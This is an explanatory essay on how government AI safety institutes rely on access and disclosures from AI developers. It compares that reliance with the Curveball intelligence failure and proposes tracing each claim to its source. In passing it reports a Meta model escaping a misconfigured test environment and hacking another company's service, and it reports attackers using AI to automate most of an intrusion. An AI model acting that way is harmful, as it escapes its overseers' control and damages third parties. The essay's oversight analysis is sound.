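# Government assessments of AI risk that rely on access and disclosures from AI developers

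## Who assesses AI risk for governments and where their evidence comes from

Several governments now employ specialists to judge how dangerous the most capable AI systems are. They assess, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could break into computer networks without human help. A small number of companies, called frontier developers, train these systems. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The government specialists rarely build comparable models themselves, so until a model is released to the public, nearly everything they know about it comes from the company that made it.

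### The public bodies

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Britain founded its institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Its staff test models, publish research on how to test them, and advise ministers and security officials. AISI is not a regulator. It does not license models, and it cannot order a company to hand one over or withhold one from release.

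The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute following a 2023 executive order. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then, by October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has published most of its work under the name CAISI.

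NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out a mixed mandate for the centre. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security. It focuses on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and the examples do not include loss of human control over AI systems. It also examines rival countries' AI systems for hidden backdoors. But NIST also describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government, and charges it with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The centre therefore both tests the companies and defends their interests abroad, which is worth remembering when reading its findings.

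CAISI is small and has lately been unsettled. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the administration made Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, director in April 2026 and reportedly pushed him out after four days. His successor resigned within months. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its evaluations. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move there, and in November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that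 political appointees will soften the findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. People outside government can no longer count on being able to read CAISI's evaluations.

The EU AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate models itself and impose fines. AISI and CAISI, by contrast, have to ask for companies' cooperation. The Office is therefore more likely to receive documents, but the companies still write them.

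### The channels

Pre-deployment access is permission from a developer to test a model before its public release. Testers typically send the model tasks over a connection that the company runs. They see first-hand whether the model succeeds or fails, but the company chooses the model version and the testing dates, and decides how much to tell them about how it trained the model.

Most of the remaining evidence comes in written documents. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, usually published when the model is released. A risk report is a broader, periodic document in which the developer argues how much risk its models pose, and it may cover models that the company uses only internally. Both rely heavily on self-run tests, which the company designs, carries out and scores on its own models. Readers of a system card see the scores and a description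 of the test, but seldom the test itself.

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside both government and the developer that test models or review the developer's claims. They include METR, a non-profit research group that measures how long and difficult a task AI agents can complete, and Irregular, a security company that runs hacking exercises for AI models. Their reports sometimes provide outside confirmation, but evaluators, like governments, need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model, and they may also have the developer as a client.

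When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can download the model and test it for as long as they like. CAISI has assessed Chinese models of this kind without needing anyone's agreement, including one from DeepSeek and GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. As a result, the American institute can examine a downloadable Chinese model more freely than an unreleased one from a San Francisco company.

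### What the voluntary agreements cover

On 29 August 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to each company's major new models "prior to and following their public release". The institute and the companies would jointly research how to measure and reduce risks. The institute would also suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda are not legally binding.

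On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In the announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST also disclosed that the government had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit the Commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, but it did not list the changes. Under the agreements, CAISI evaluates models before and after release. It had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. Officials from other agencies may take part through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which matters because a good test of weapons knowledge may need secret questions and answers.

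The most useful term concerns safeguards. A released model normally refuses dangerous requests because of its training and the filters that the company places around it. Someone who tests such a model for knowledge of nerve agents may end up measuring how well it refuses. To find out what the model could do if the refusals failed, or if a thief stole it, the tester needs a version without these safeguards. NIST wrote that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, but it did not say how many evaluations went ahead without one. Nothing in the public description obliges a company to supply such a version.

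Companies also decide whether to take part at all and how to respond to the results. NIST called the product improvements that follow from testing "voluntary", so a company that receives a worrying result may fix the problem or release the model anyway. NIST summarised the agreements without publishing them, so outsiders cannot check how many days of access they promise or whether a company may object to publication. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, it had still not released the text on 10 September.

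In June 2026 the New York Times reported that US officials were pressing Meta to sign the agreement. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Meta as the only major American developer that had not signed. The other five had already submitted their latest models, according to the Korean news publisher Herald Corp, citing the same report. The headline of Hale (2026), *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, suggested that Meta was close to signing. As far as the public record shows, it had not signed by early December.

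Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, named in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess them, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. These promises concern how a company checks itself, and they do not replace an agreement that gives government testers access to a model.

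The British arrangements are similar. Leading developers agreed in principle to government testing before release at the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, and the British government has since signed non-binding memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI and a partnership with Google DeepMind. Microsoft signed an agreement with AISI alongside its American one, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*, though that is a weak source. AISI has more money than CAISI and a steadier position, which plausibly lets it run better tests but doesn't give it a right of access to companies' models. The two institutes also don't provide separate views of a company's conduct, since much the same companies supply both with models, on terms that the companies can decline.

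### One source or several

Five American developers now submit models to CAISI. When all five report much the same thing, their agreement is less reassuring than agreement among five independent sources would be, for two reasons that apply to different kinds of claim.

Only the developer of an unreleased model is in a position to know whether, for example, it can give real help to someone making a nerve agent. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot see what each other's unreleased models can do. So although five companies are in the programme, each claim of this kind has only one source, because the other four companies' evidence is about different models.

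Claims about the industry as a whole are harder to assess. If every developer maintained that present safeguards are good enough to prevent serious misuse, they would all be talking about the same thing. But they would also share an interest in the answer, since each would gain from lighter rules, or at least from rules shaped around what it already does. The September accord is some evidence of this shared interest. The heads of five competing developers, along with the chip-maker Nvidia, signed a single text on how they should be supervised, which allowed that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". There is no public sign that the companies have also agreed on what to tell regulators. But if each has the same reason to be optimistic, their reports will lean the same way without any coordination.

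Suppose, for illustration, that a company would give a reassuring report nine times in ten if the safeguards were good enough and three times in ten if they were not. One reassuring report then multiplies the odds that the safeguards are good enough by three, and five independent reports multiply them by 243 (3⁵). But if whatever misled one company would have misled all five, the five reports multiply the odds only by three. In practice, the combined effect presumably lies between these extremes, and an analyst who simply counts reports assumes the larger one.

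Evidence from different developers is less independent when they share an evaluator. In August 2026 OpenAI published a report on a hacking exercise that had gone wrong because the contractor Irregular had misconfigured the test environment. A day later Meta confirmed that a misconfiguration by Irregular had let one of Meta's models onto the internet, where it broke into another company's service. *Uh-Oh. Which Company's AI Model Is Reportedly a Hacker Now, Too?* (Pearl, 2026) describes both incidents. If Irregular had made a subtler error, such as a scoring mistake, the two rivals might have published the same wrong result, and it would have looked like agreement.

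AI developers compete fiercely, and each stands to gain if a rival's safety claims turn out to be false, so they have a reason to check one another. President Trump seemed to have something like this in mind when he told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other", as reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic did this on a small scale in the summer of 2025, when they ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results, some of them unflattering. But the models were already on sale, and each company had agreed to the exercise. Competition is therefore a decent check on products that rivals can buy, but a poor one on those they have never seen.

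The companies' interests differ too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has called publicly for a slowdown in AI development, told reporters on the day of the accord that the technology "has very real risks". OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which would be unexpected from a company hoping to avoid scrutiny, although a company might well prefer a friendly federal tester to fifty state regulators. The companies also disclose different things. OpenAI published its own account of the Irregular exercise, while Meta commented after the news site The Information had broken the story. Such differences are useful because once one client of a testing company has disclosed a fault, an analyst can reasonably ask the other clients about it, and a refusal to answer is also informative.

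On balance, it seems right to be cautious by default and count the evidence on each unreleased model as one source, and to count agreement among five developers that the industry is safe as much closer to one source than to five. The case for counting a company's disclosure separately is much stronger when it hurts the company's own interest or contradicts a rival on a matter both can observe.

Much of the evidence that AI developers give governments is probably accurate, and for some questions it is the only evidence available. Governments still have to decide what they can conclude from evidence that the developers chose to provide. US intelligence analysts were in a comparable position before the Iraq war with a defector codenamed Curveball, whom they knew almost entirely through a foreign service that controlled access to him.

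## How US intelligence came to rely on Curveball

In November 1999 an Iraqi who described himself as a chemical engineer arrived in Munich and asked for asylum. He told German intelligence officers that Iraq was making biological weapons in laboratories mounted on trucks. He had invented the story, but US intelligence agencies relied mainly on him when they stated with "high confidence" in October 2002 that Iraq had biological weapons. Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated his account to the United Nations Security Council in February 2003, and the United States invaded Iraq the following month.

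Most of what the public knows about the case comes from a commission on weapons of mass destruction (WMD) that President George W. Bush set up. Its members had access to every document the agencies had used. In the letter that opens the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), they told Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. The report's chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, tells Curveball's story in detail but doesn't name the foreign intelligence service involved or most of the officials. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, from April 2005, identified the service as Germany's. Prados (2007), in *The Record on Curveball*, used declassified records and officials' memoirs to name several of the people involved.

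### A source whom Americans could not question

American analysts had reason to suspect Iraq. In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected and Iraq admitted to having made some 30,000 litres of biological agent, and the analysts learned that they had badly underestimated its biological weapons before the 1991 Gulf War. After UN inspectors left in 1998, the CIA had no dedicated source of its own in Iraq reporting on these weapons. In 1999 its analysts thought Iraq could restart production within months, but they had no reliable evidence that it had done so.

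Curveball seemed to fill a gap in US intelligence. The German foreign intelligence service, the BND, interviewed him and shared the results with the United States from early 2000, but it would not let Americans question him. American officials heard at various times that he disliked Americans and that he spoke no English. The BND was acting as a liaison service, a foreign service that shares information and decides what its partner may see. Its partner was the Defense HUMINT Service, the human intelligence arm of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Curveball spoke in English and Arabic, according to Prados, the Germans wrote down his answers in German, and the DIA translated them into English. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA sent other agencies 95 of these reports.

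Curveball gave a detailed account. He said that Iraq had moved its programme onto trucks in 1995 to evade inspectors, and that one unit had begun producing biological agent as early as 1997. He also claimed to have been present in 1998 when an accident during production killed twelve workers.

### From "could have" to "has"

Over the next two years the agencies' wording grew stronger much faster than their evidence did. In December 2000 CIA analysts accurately described their evidence, writing that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested Iraq had produced biological agents and that they could not confirm it. In October 2001 WINPAC, the CIA's centre for analysing foreign weapons programmes, judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents. By late September 2002 George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, was telling senators that "we know" Iraq had developed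 mobile production units.

In the late 1990s, US intelligence agencies had held that Iraq could have biological weapons. In the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, they stated that Iraq "has" them, and that its programme was larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War. Such estimates are their most authoritative joint judgements, but the agencies prepared this one in a hurry because a senator had requested it only three weeks before it was due. Iraq's civilian factories that could also make weapons and its failure to account for its old stocks contributed to the new judgement. But the WMD Commission concluded that the change depended largely on the mobile laboratories, for which the agencies relied primarily on Curveball.

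Curveball's reports also influenced assessments of Iraq's chemical weapons, though he was not a source on them. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the WMD Commission that he and his colleagues had been moving towards the view that Iraq had little of a chemical programme until Curveball's reports "pushed" them the other way. They reasoned that if Iraq was hiding biological weapons, it was probably hiding chemical ones too. The Commission called this layering, which means basing one judgement on another without carrying over the doubts about the first.

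### The conduit

Somebody should have vetted Curveball by checking that he had the access he claimed, was reliable and was not controlled by anyone else. Defense HUMINT did not try. Its officials told the WMD Commission that they were merely a "conduit" for his reports and that if the analysts believed the information, the source was valid. But the analysts had only the reports. From these they could judge whether his story was consistent and technically possible, and whether a man in the job he described might know such things, but not whether he had ever held that job.

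Defense HUMINT argued that it could not vet Curveball because it could not meet him. The WMD Commission agreed that Germany's refusal to allow access made vetting harder, but disagreed that it made vetting impossible. It pointed out that the CIA's Directorate of Operations, which runs the agency's human sources, routinely tries to vet people it has no access to.

Without interviewing Curveball, officers of the Directorate noticed that his reporting had improved suspiciously over time and had declined once he received the equivalent of a green card. They also noticed that the parts of his story the agencies could confirm were available in published sources or came from images of places that may not have been restricted. None of this proved that he was lying, but it was enough to show that the agencies did not know whether to believe him. The most damaging evidence came from his former supervisors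 and family in Iraq, whom American investigators could not reach until after the invasion.

In February 2003 a CIA officer wrote to Defense HUMINT, concerned that nobody had vetted Curveball. A division chief there told a subordinate he was "shocked" by the suggestion that Curveball might be unreliable. The subordinate replied that the CIA was "up to their old tricks", and accidentally sent the reply to the CIA as well.

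### Technical detail and the wall

WINPAC's analysts examined the substance of Curveball's claims and found it convincing. A CIA memorandum of December 2002 lists their reasons. The reporting was detailed and technical, and other intelligence confirmed that buildings he described existed. UN inspectors had found Iraqi military documents that discussed "mobile fermentation". American contractors had reproduced his design and found that it worked. A second Iraqi émigré had reported something similar.

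All but the last of these reasons would hold nearly as well for a well-informed liar as for an honest witness. An engineer can describe a working fermenter without ever having seen one on a truck. Margaret Henoch, the CIA officer who argued most strongly against Curveball, made much the same objection at the time. She said the supposed confirmation showed only that he had been to a place, not that he knew of any weapons work there.

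In 2001, at the Germans' request, Curveball built a model and drew sketches of a site where he said the trailers drove in and out of the buildings. Analysts identified it as Djerf al-Naddaf, near Baghdad. That same year, two foreign services pointed out that overhead images showed a wall across the trailers' path. The CIA's analysts set the discrepancy aside and speculated that the wall was a temporary structure put up to fool American satellites. There were some grounds for this, since they had information from 1998 that the Iraqis had broken part of the wall and rebuilt it. UN inspectors found that the wall was permanent when they visited on 9 February 2003, four days after Powell's speech and before the invasion. After the war, analysts saw for themselves that it was solid and six feet high. Images dated it to May 1997, which suggested that Curveball had not been there when it went up.

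Analysts had reason to suspect deception, because Iraq had hidden weapons before. But deception could explain away any contrary evidence. When satellites failed to find a mobile unit that another source had reported, analysts concluded that Iraq was hiding it from the satellites. In one memorandum, the CIA told a senior policymaker that years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors "indicate they are well hidden". The WMD Commission noted that the analysts seemed never to have considered that there was nothing to find. In effect, they had come to require proof that Iraq did not have the weapons, and it is hard to see what proof would have satisfied them.

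### What the estimate left out

In the October 2002 estimate, the agencies attributed their information about the mobile laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources". Of the four sources, Curveball had provided nearly 100 reports and the other three had provided one each.

An Iraqi asylum seeker told Defense HUMINT in June 2001 that Iraq had transportable facilities for making biological agents. In October 2003, he flatly contradicted that claim. CIA analysts asked Defense HUMINT to find out why, and heard nothing more. Defense HUMINT never recalled or corrected the original report.

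Another corroborator described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars. The CIA later discovered that he was not the original source of the information. It could not learn who was, because a foreign service feared leaks and would not identify the person.

The remaining source, an Iraqi major who had defected, came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that campaigned for Saddam's overthrow. He reported that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories. Defense HUMINT first interviewed him in February 2002. Soon afterwards a foreign service and the CIA both judged him a fabricator, and in May Defense HUMINT issued a notice to that effect. But it did not recall his report or attach the notice to it, so the report stayed in analysts' databases without a warning. To know it was unreliable, analysts would have had to remember the notice and recognise the report as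 his. In July they began using his information again. The estimate cited a *Vanity Fair* article that had quoted him as an unnamed defector.

When the agencies issued the estimate, they already knew that one of the three corroborators was a liar, and they had misunderstood where another got his information. They also described Curveball as "deemed credible", apparently meaning that his reporting was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have thought they meant he was trustworthy. They did not mention that Americans had never been able to question him about his claims, or that the BND had trouble managing him.

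The WMD Commission did not blame the analysts for the agencies' failure to collect much evidence about Iraq's weapons. Iraq was a closed police state, and only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew some of the decisions that mattered. But the commission did blame the analysts for "not telling policymakers just how little evidence they had". Even if the agencies could not have collected more in 2002, they could have written in a sentence that the claim depended on one man whom they had not questioned.

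The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) examined the same estimate and came out nine months before the Commission's report. According to PBS's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004), the senators found that the estimate's conclusions either overstated the underlying reporting or were not supported by it. The WMD Commission went further and doubted whether the agencies should have based so broad a conclusion on one source they had not questioned, even if they had had no reason to suspect him.

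### How the warnings stalled

Some officials had reason to suspect Curveball, and the first signs came within months. In May 2000 a Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA met him to check for signs that he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. The result was inconclusive, but the officer noticed that Curveball had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. The officer mentioned this informally to colleagues at the CIA. It reached supervisors there in writing on 4 February 2003, the day before Powell's speech. In early 2001, the BND had also reported that Curveball was "out of control" and that it could not find him. WINPAC's analysts saw that message, but analysts at other agencies did not.

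In April 2002 a second foreign service receiving Curveball's reporting told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of what he said because of the technical detail. But it had found inconsistencies, and some of his behaviour seemed typical of fabricators. Officially, both this service and the BND continued to support him, so an analyst who wanted reassurance could cite them both.

That autumn the CIA again asked for direct access to Curveball. Tyler Drumheller, who headed the Directorate of Operations' European division, raised the request over lunch with a German intelligence representative in Washington. By Drumheller's account, the representative said that Curveball was "crazy", had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and warned that the BND would deny all this in public to avoid embarrassment. Drumheller says he passed the remarks on to his superiors, his staff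 and WINPAC, but thought them "no big deal" because he assumed the agencies had other evidence and could not imagine that Curveball was "it".

On 19 December 2002, an assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, called a meeting to settle how far to trust Curveball. Henoch, who worked under Drumheller, argued that the CIA had not been able to vet him and should not rely on him. A WINPAC analyst argued just as strongly that his reporting was detailed, accurate and corroborated. The assistant regarded the analyst as the "master" of the case and played down Henoch's objections in his written summary. Henoch says she then took them to James Pavitt, the head of the Directorate of Operations, who told her that she was not qualified to judge Curveball and that the analysts should do it. Pavitt does not recall the meeting, but told the WMD Commission that he would have agreed that the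 analysts should judge Curveball. This left the decision to people who had already based their assessments on his reporting.

On 20 December the BND again refused access, but it allowed the United States to use the information publicly if it protected the source. In late January Powell began several days of sessions at CIA headquarters to remove anything doubtful from his speech. He left out the claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger because officials had told him of doubts about it, but they did not tell him of the doubts about Curveball. On 27 January the CIA's station in Germany had cabled that nobody had been able to verify Curveball's reporting. On 3 February Drumheller's division wrote to McLaughlin's assistant that the BND "cannot vouch for the validity of the information". The same day the assistant wrote to Drumheller to find out from the station where Curveball was and to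 guard against "unwelcome surprises", such as his talking to the press.

On 5 February, Powell presented Curveball's story as an eyewitness account that other sources had corroborated, one of whom was the known fabricator. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the fabrication notice had attended the preparatory meetings on 2 and 3 February, but had not realised that the speech drew on the fabricator's report.

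### The recall

In the spring of 2003 American-led forces found two trailers in Iraq, and the CIA announced that they were probably mobile weapons plants. Curveball identified familiar components in photographs of them. Investigators later determined that the trailers were almost certainly built to make hydrogen. In the summer and autumn of 2003, CIA analysts in Iraq interviewed the people he had named as designers of the programme, and none of them had heard of him. His supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret work began. By January 2004 the CIA had obtained travel records showing that he was abroad at the time of the fatal accident he claimed to have witnessed.

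The BND finally let CIA officers question Curveball in March 2004, after Tenet intervened and despite objections from senior German officers who threatened to resign. Curveball could not explain the wall. In May 2004, more than a year after the invasion, the CIA and Defense HUMINT recalled all his reports. The CIA's best guess was that he had lied to get asylum, and it found no evidence that the Iraqi National Congress or anyone else had coached him.

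### Conflicting memories and political pressure

Officials disagree about who knew what before the speech. Drumheller says he told McLaughlin that Curveball might be a fabricator, and that McLaughlin replied, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." McLaughlin remembers no such meeting and says it is inconceivable that he would have let suspect material through. Drumheller also says he warned Tenet by phone around midnight before the speech, and that Tenet answered "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted. Tenet remembers an earlier call, in which he asked only for a phone number. According to Tenet's memoir, the German at the lunch later denied calling Curveball a fabricator and said he had only warned that Curveball was a single source whom nobody could verify.

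Prados finds Tenet's and McLaughlin's denials hard to reconcile with the other evidence. The WMD Commission took no sworn testimony and had no authority to assign personal blame, so it left the dispute open. It was confident that doubts had reached McLaughlin in some form, but observed that the criticism softened when officials wrote it down and as it moved up the chain of command. That would be a serious fault in the CIA's procedures whoever remembers correctly.

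Critics have more sharply disputed the WMD Commission's conclusion that there was no evidence political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. The analysts it interviewed all denied that it had, and a 2003 inquiry by the CIA's ombudsman had found no evidence of it either. The commission did accept that the expectation of war made analysts more willing to believe weak evidence.

Cirincione (2005), in *You Can't Handle the Truth*, rejected the finding. He worked at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute whose own study had judged the pressure on analysts "unusually intense" (passage reprinted in Carnegie Endowment, 2004). Cirincione asked why the same managers using the same methods had produced more cautious estimates before 2002. He pointed to two analysts who had to leave WINPAC after pressing it to correct its assessments, one of them because he had concluded that Curveball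 was lying. He also objected that the Commission had not questioned the president or the vice-president.

The argument about timing is weak for biological weapons, because the agencies began raising their assessment in 2000, when Curveball's reports arrived, and WINPAC was already asserting in October 2001 that Iraq was producing agents. The analysts' departures, which came after the invasion, are good evidence that managers resisted admitting the error, but not that anyone had ordered it.

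Cirincione's point about whom the Commission questioned is much stronger. The Commission's mandate did not cover how policymakers used intelligence, and most of its evidence on pressure came from analysts who would have had to admit bending their judgements. The Senate Intelligence Committee had postponed its own review of officials' public statements, and the White House had refused to show the committee the president's daily intelligence briefs. So neither inquiry could rule out pressure from above. In Curveball's case, though, poor handling of the evidence seems enough to explain the original mistake, and a wish to please superiors may explain why it lasted so long.

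### The failures in order

Governments that rely on AI developers can repeat the mistakes the agencies made with evidence they could not check, even though there is no public sign that a developer has given a government fabricated evidence like Curveball's. Most of what follows would have been a mistake even if he had been honest.

1. The collectors passed on reports without vetting the source, and counted the analysts' belief as vetting.
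2. The agencies could not question the source, and reached a high-confidence judgement on his word anyway.
3. The analysts took technical detail as evidence that the source was telling the truth.
4. The analysts explained away contrary evidence with a theory that would have explained away any contrary evidence.
5. The authors of the estimate presented one main source as several, and did not establish where the others had got their information.
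6. The collectors declared a source a fabricator but left his report in circulation.
7. Some officials knew of the doubts but not how much depended on the source. Others knew both and did not tell the people making the decision.
8. The authors of the estimate did not tell its readers how little evidence they had.
9. The CIA was slow to withdraw the false reports, and its managers pushed out analysts who asked for a correction.

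## Tracing each claim in an assessment to the party that produced it

In the October 2002 estimate, US agencies did not make clear to readers that Curveball had supplied nearly all the reports about Iraq's mobile laboratories. An analyst who writes or judges an AI assessment can avoid this mistake by making a table with one row for each factual claim and recording who produced the evidence for it. This should come before any argument about whether the claims are true, because until analysts know that a claim came from OpenAI, for example, they can't tell who else might be able to confirm it.

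### The claim table

A claim is a single statement that could be true or false on its own. "The model scored 63% and is safe to release" contains two claims, and they may have different origins. For each one, the analyst answers six questions:

1. Who produced the observation? This means whoever ran the test or saw the event, not whoever wrote about it last.
2. Which model version did they observe, when, and with what safeguards?
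3. Who designed the test, including the scoring and the pass mark?
4. Who chose what to publish?
5. Who could edit the text before publication?
6. Did the assessor see raw data, such as transcripts of the model's attempts, or only a summary?

Where analysts can't find an answer, they should write "not stated" and not guess, because the gaps show them what to ask the company.

A trial in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 is a good first example. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other participants also had Claude. The control group scored 25% on average and the people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. All the participants made critical errors. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of 5 or more would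 mean significant additional risk and that 2.8 or less would be acceptable. It thought 2.5 was close enough to the limit that it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | People with Claude Opus 4 write better plans for acquiring a biological weapon than people with the internet alone |
| Who produced the observation | Anthropic ran the trial, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans |
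| Model version | Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards |
| Who designed the test | Anthropic, with a Deloitte scoring rubric |
| Who chose what to publish | Anthropic, which keeps some thresholds and results secret because they are sensitive |
| Who could edit the text | Anthropic |
| Raw data or summary | Summary: average scores and charts, but not the plans |

Deloitte's involvement doesn't make this an outside test, because Anthropic chose the question, set the thresholds and wrote the account. The last entry in the table depends on who fills it in. Anthropic shares its complete assessment with the partners that test its models before release, so an analyst at AISI might be able to write "full assessment" where a member of the public has to write "summary".

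### A scale of origin

The analyst can then sort the rows into three categories, according to how much control the developer had over the evidence:

- Developer statement: the developer made the observation and reported it. Self-run tests belong here, and so do a company's accounts of how criminals have misused its products.
- Test on granted access: someone else made the observation, using a model or data that the developer could have withheld.
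- Evidence obtained without the developer: the developer neither supplied the evidence nor could have withheld it. Examples are tests of downloadable models, tests that anyone could run as a paying customer, and the records of a company that hackers attacked.

In doubtful cases, the analyst can ask whether the developer could have stopped the observation or its publication. A contractor's result counts as a developer statement if the developer decides what the public sees of it. An AI safety institute's results can fall into either of the other two categories, because the institute could test the public version of a model as an ordinary customer. The analyst therefore needs to know when the test took place as well as who ran it.

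The scale measures control, not accuracy. A developer's statement may well be true, and how much to discount it depends on other factors, such as whether the company gains from it.

### Ten claims about cyberattacks

The *International AI Safety Report* is probably the best-known government-backed assessment of advanced AI. Governments commissioned the series after the Bletchley Park summit, the British government publishes it, and AISI provides part of the secretariat. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise the writers, who had full discretion over the text. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed a draft and could comment on it but not insist on changes.

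The section on cyberattacks in the second edition is worth tracing because it draws on company reports, competitions and academic work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) marks with an asterisk every reference that an AI company published or most of whose authors work for one. The asterisks make tracing much easier, but they don't replace the scale, because they also mark work from security firms such as CrowdStrike, which don't train frontier models. They also don't show whether an outside tester needed a developer's permission.

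The ten claims below come from the section's main text, starting with how attackers already use AI and ending with how far they have automated attacks. They are the cited statements about what particular attackers, AI systems or researchers did. The list leaves out the benchmark chart, a table of trends, and general remarks about capabilities or testing methods. Another analyst applying the same rule might add or drop a row or two.

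| Claim | Who produced the observation | Who designed the test | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underground markets sell ready-made AI hacking tools and AI-generated ransomware | Anthropic, Google | No test | Developer statement |
| Groups linked to states use AI to improve their hacking | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | No test | Developer statement |
| Such groups have used AI to analyse known software flaws and write code for hacking tools | Google | No test | Developer statement |
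| An AI system came in the top 3% of a school-level hacking contest but solved nothing in a professional one | Anthropic | Contest organisers | Developer statement |
| Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in a widely used database engine | Google | No test | Developer statement |
| One AI system found 77% of the flaws planted in a competition | DARPA, a competing team | DARPA | Without the developer |
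| Experimental malware contacted an AI service while running | Google | No test | Developer statement |
| An attacker automated 80–90% of the work of an intrusion | Anthropic | No test | Developer statement |
| AI systems probed networks for weaknesses in a laboratory | Academic researchers | The researchers | Without the developer |
| AI systems lose track of long attacks and fail to recover from simple errors | Anthropic, academic researchers | Each for their own tests | Mixed |

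Seven of the ten claims are developer statements, two come from evidence obtained without the developer, and one is mixed. None comes from a test that used access granted by the developer. The table omits the other columns because their entries hardly vary. None of the ten claims includes a model version (Big Sleep is an agent, and the model it runs on could change). In every row, the observers published their own findings, and the citations are to published accounts, not raw logs.

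None of the claims comes from a test that used access granted by a developer, which is surprising given AISI's role in the secretariat. AISI had tested more than 30 leading models since November 2023. But according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies before that report. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of the results, came out in December 2025, perhaps too late for an assessment that appeared two months later.

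Some of the seven developer statements would be easy to check. The contest organisers presumably have a record of how Claude placed. The US government's vulnerability database, which Bengio and colleagues also cite, lists the flaw that Google found, although an entry there can't establish that an AI found it. Security companies see attacks on their customers' networks, and the section's table of trends quotes several of them on criminals' use of AI. That general claim therefore doesn't depend only on the developers, but the 80–90% figure depends on Anthropic alone.

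One section can't represent the whole assessment. Developer statements presumably make up a smaller share of the section on jobs, where economists have their own data. But in the section on biological and chemical weapons, the chart comparing AI systems with human experts cites only documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

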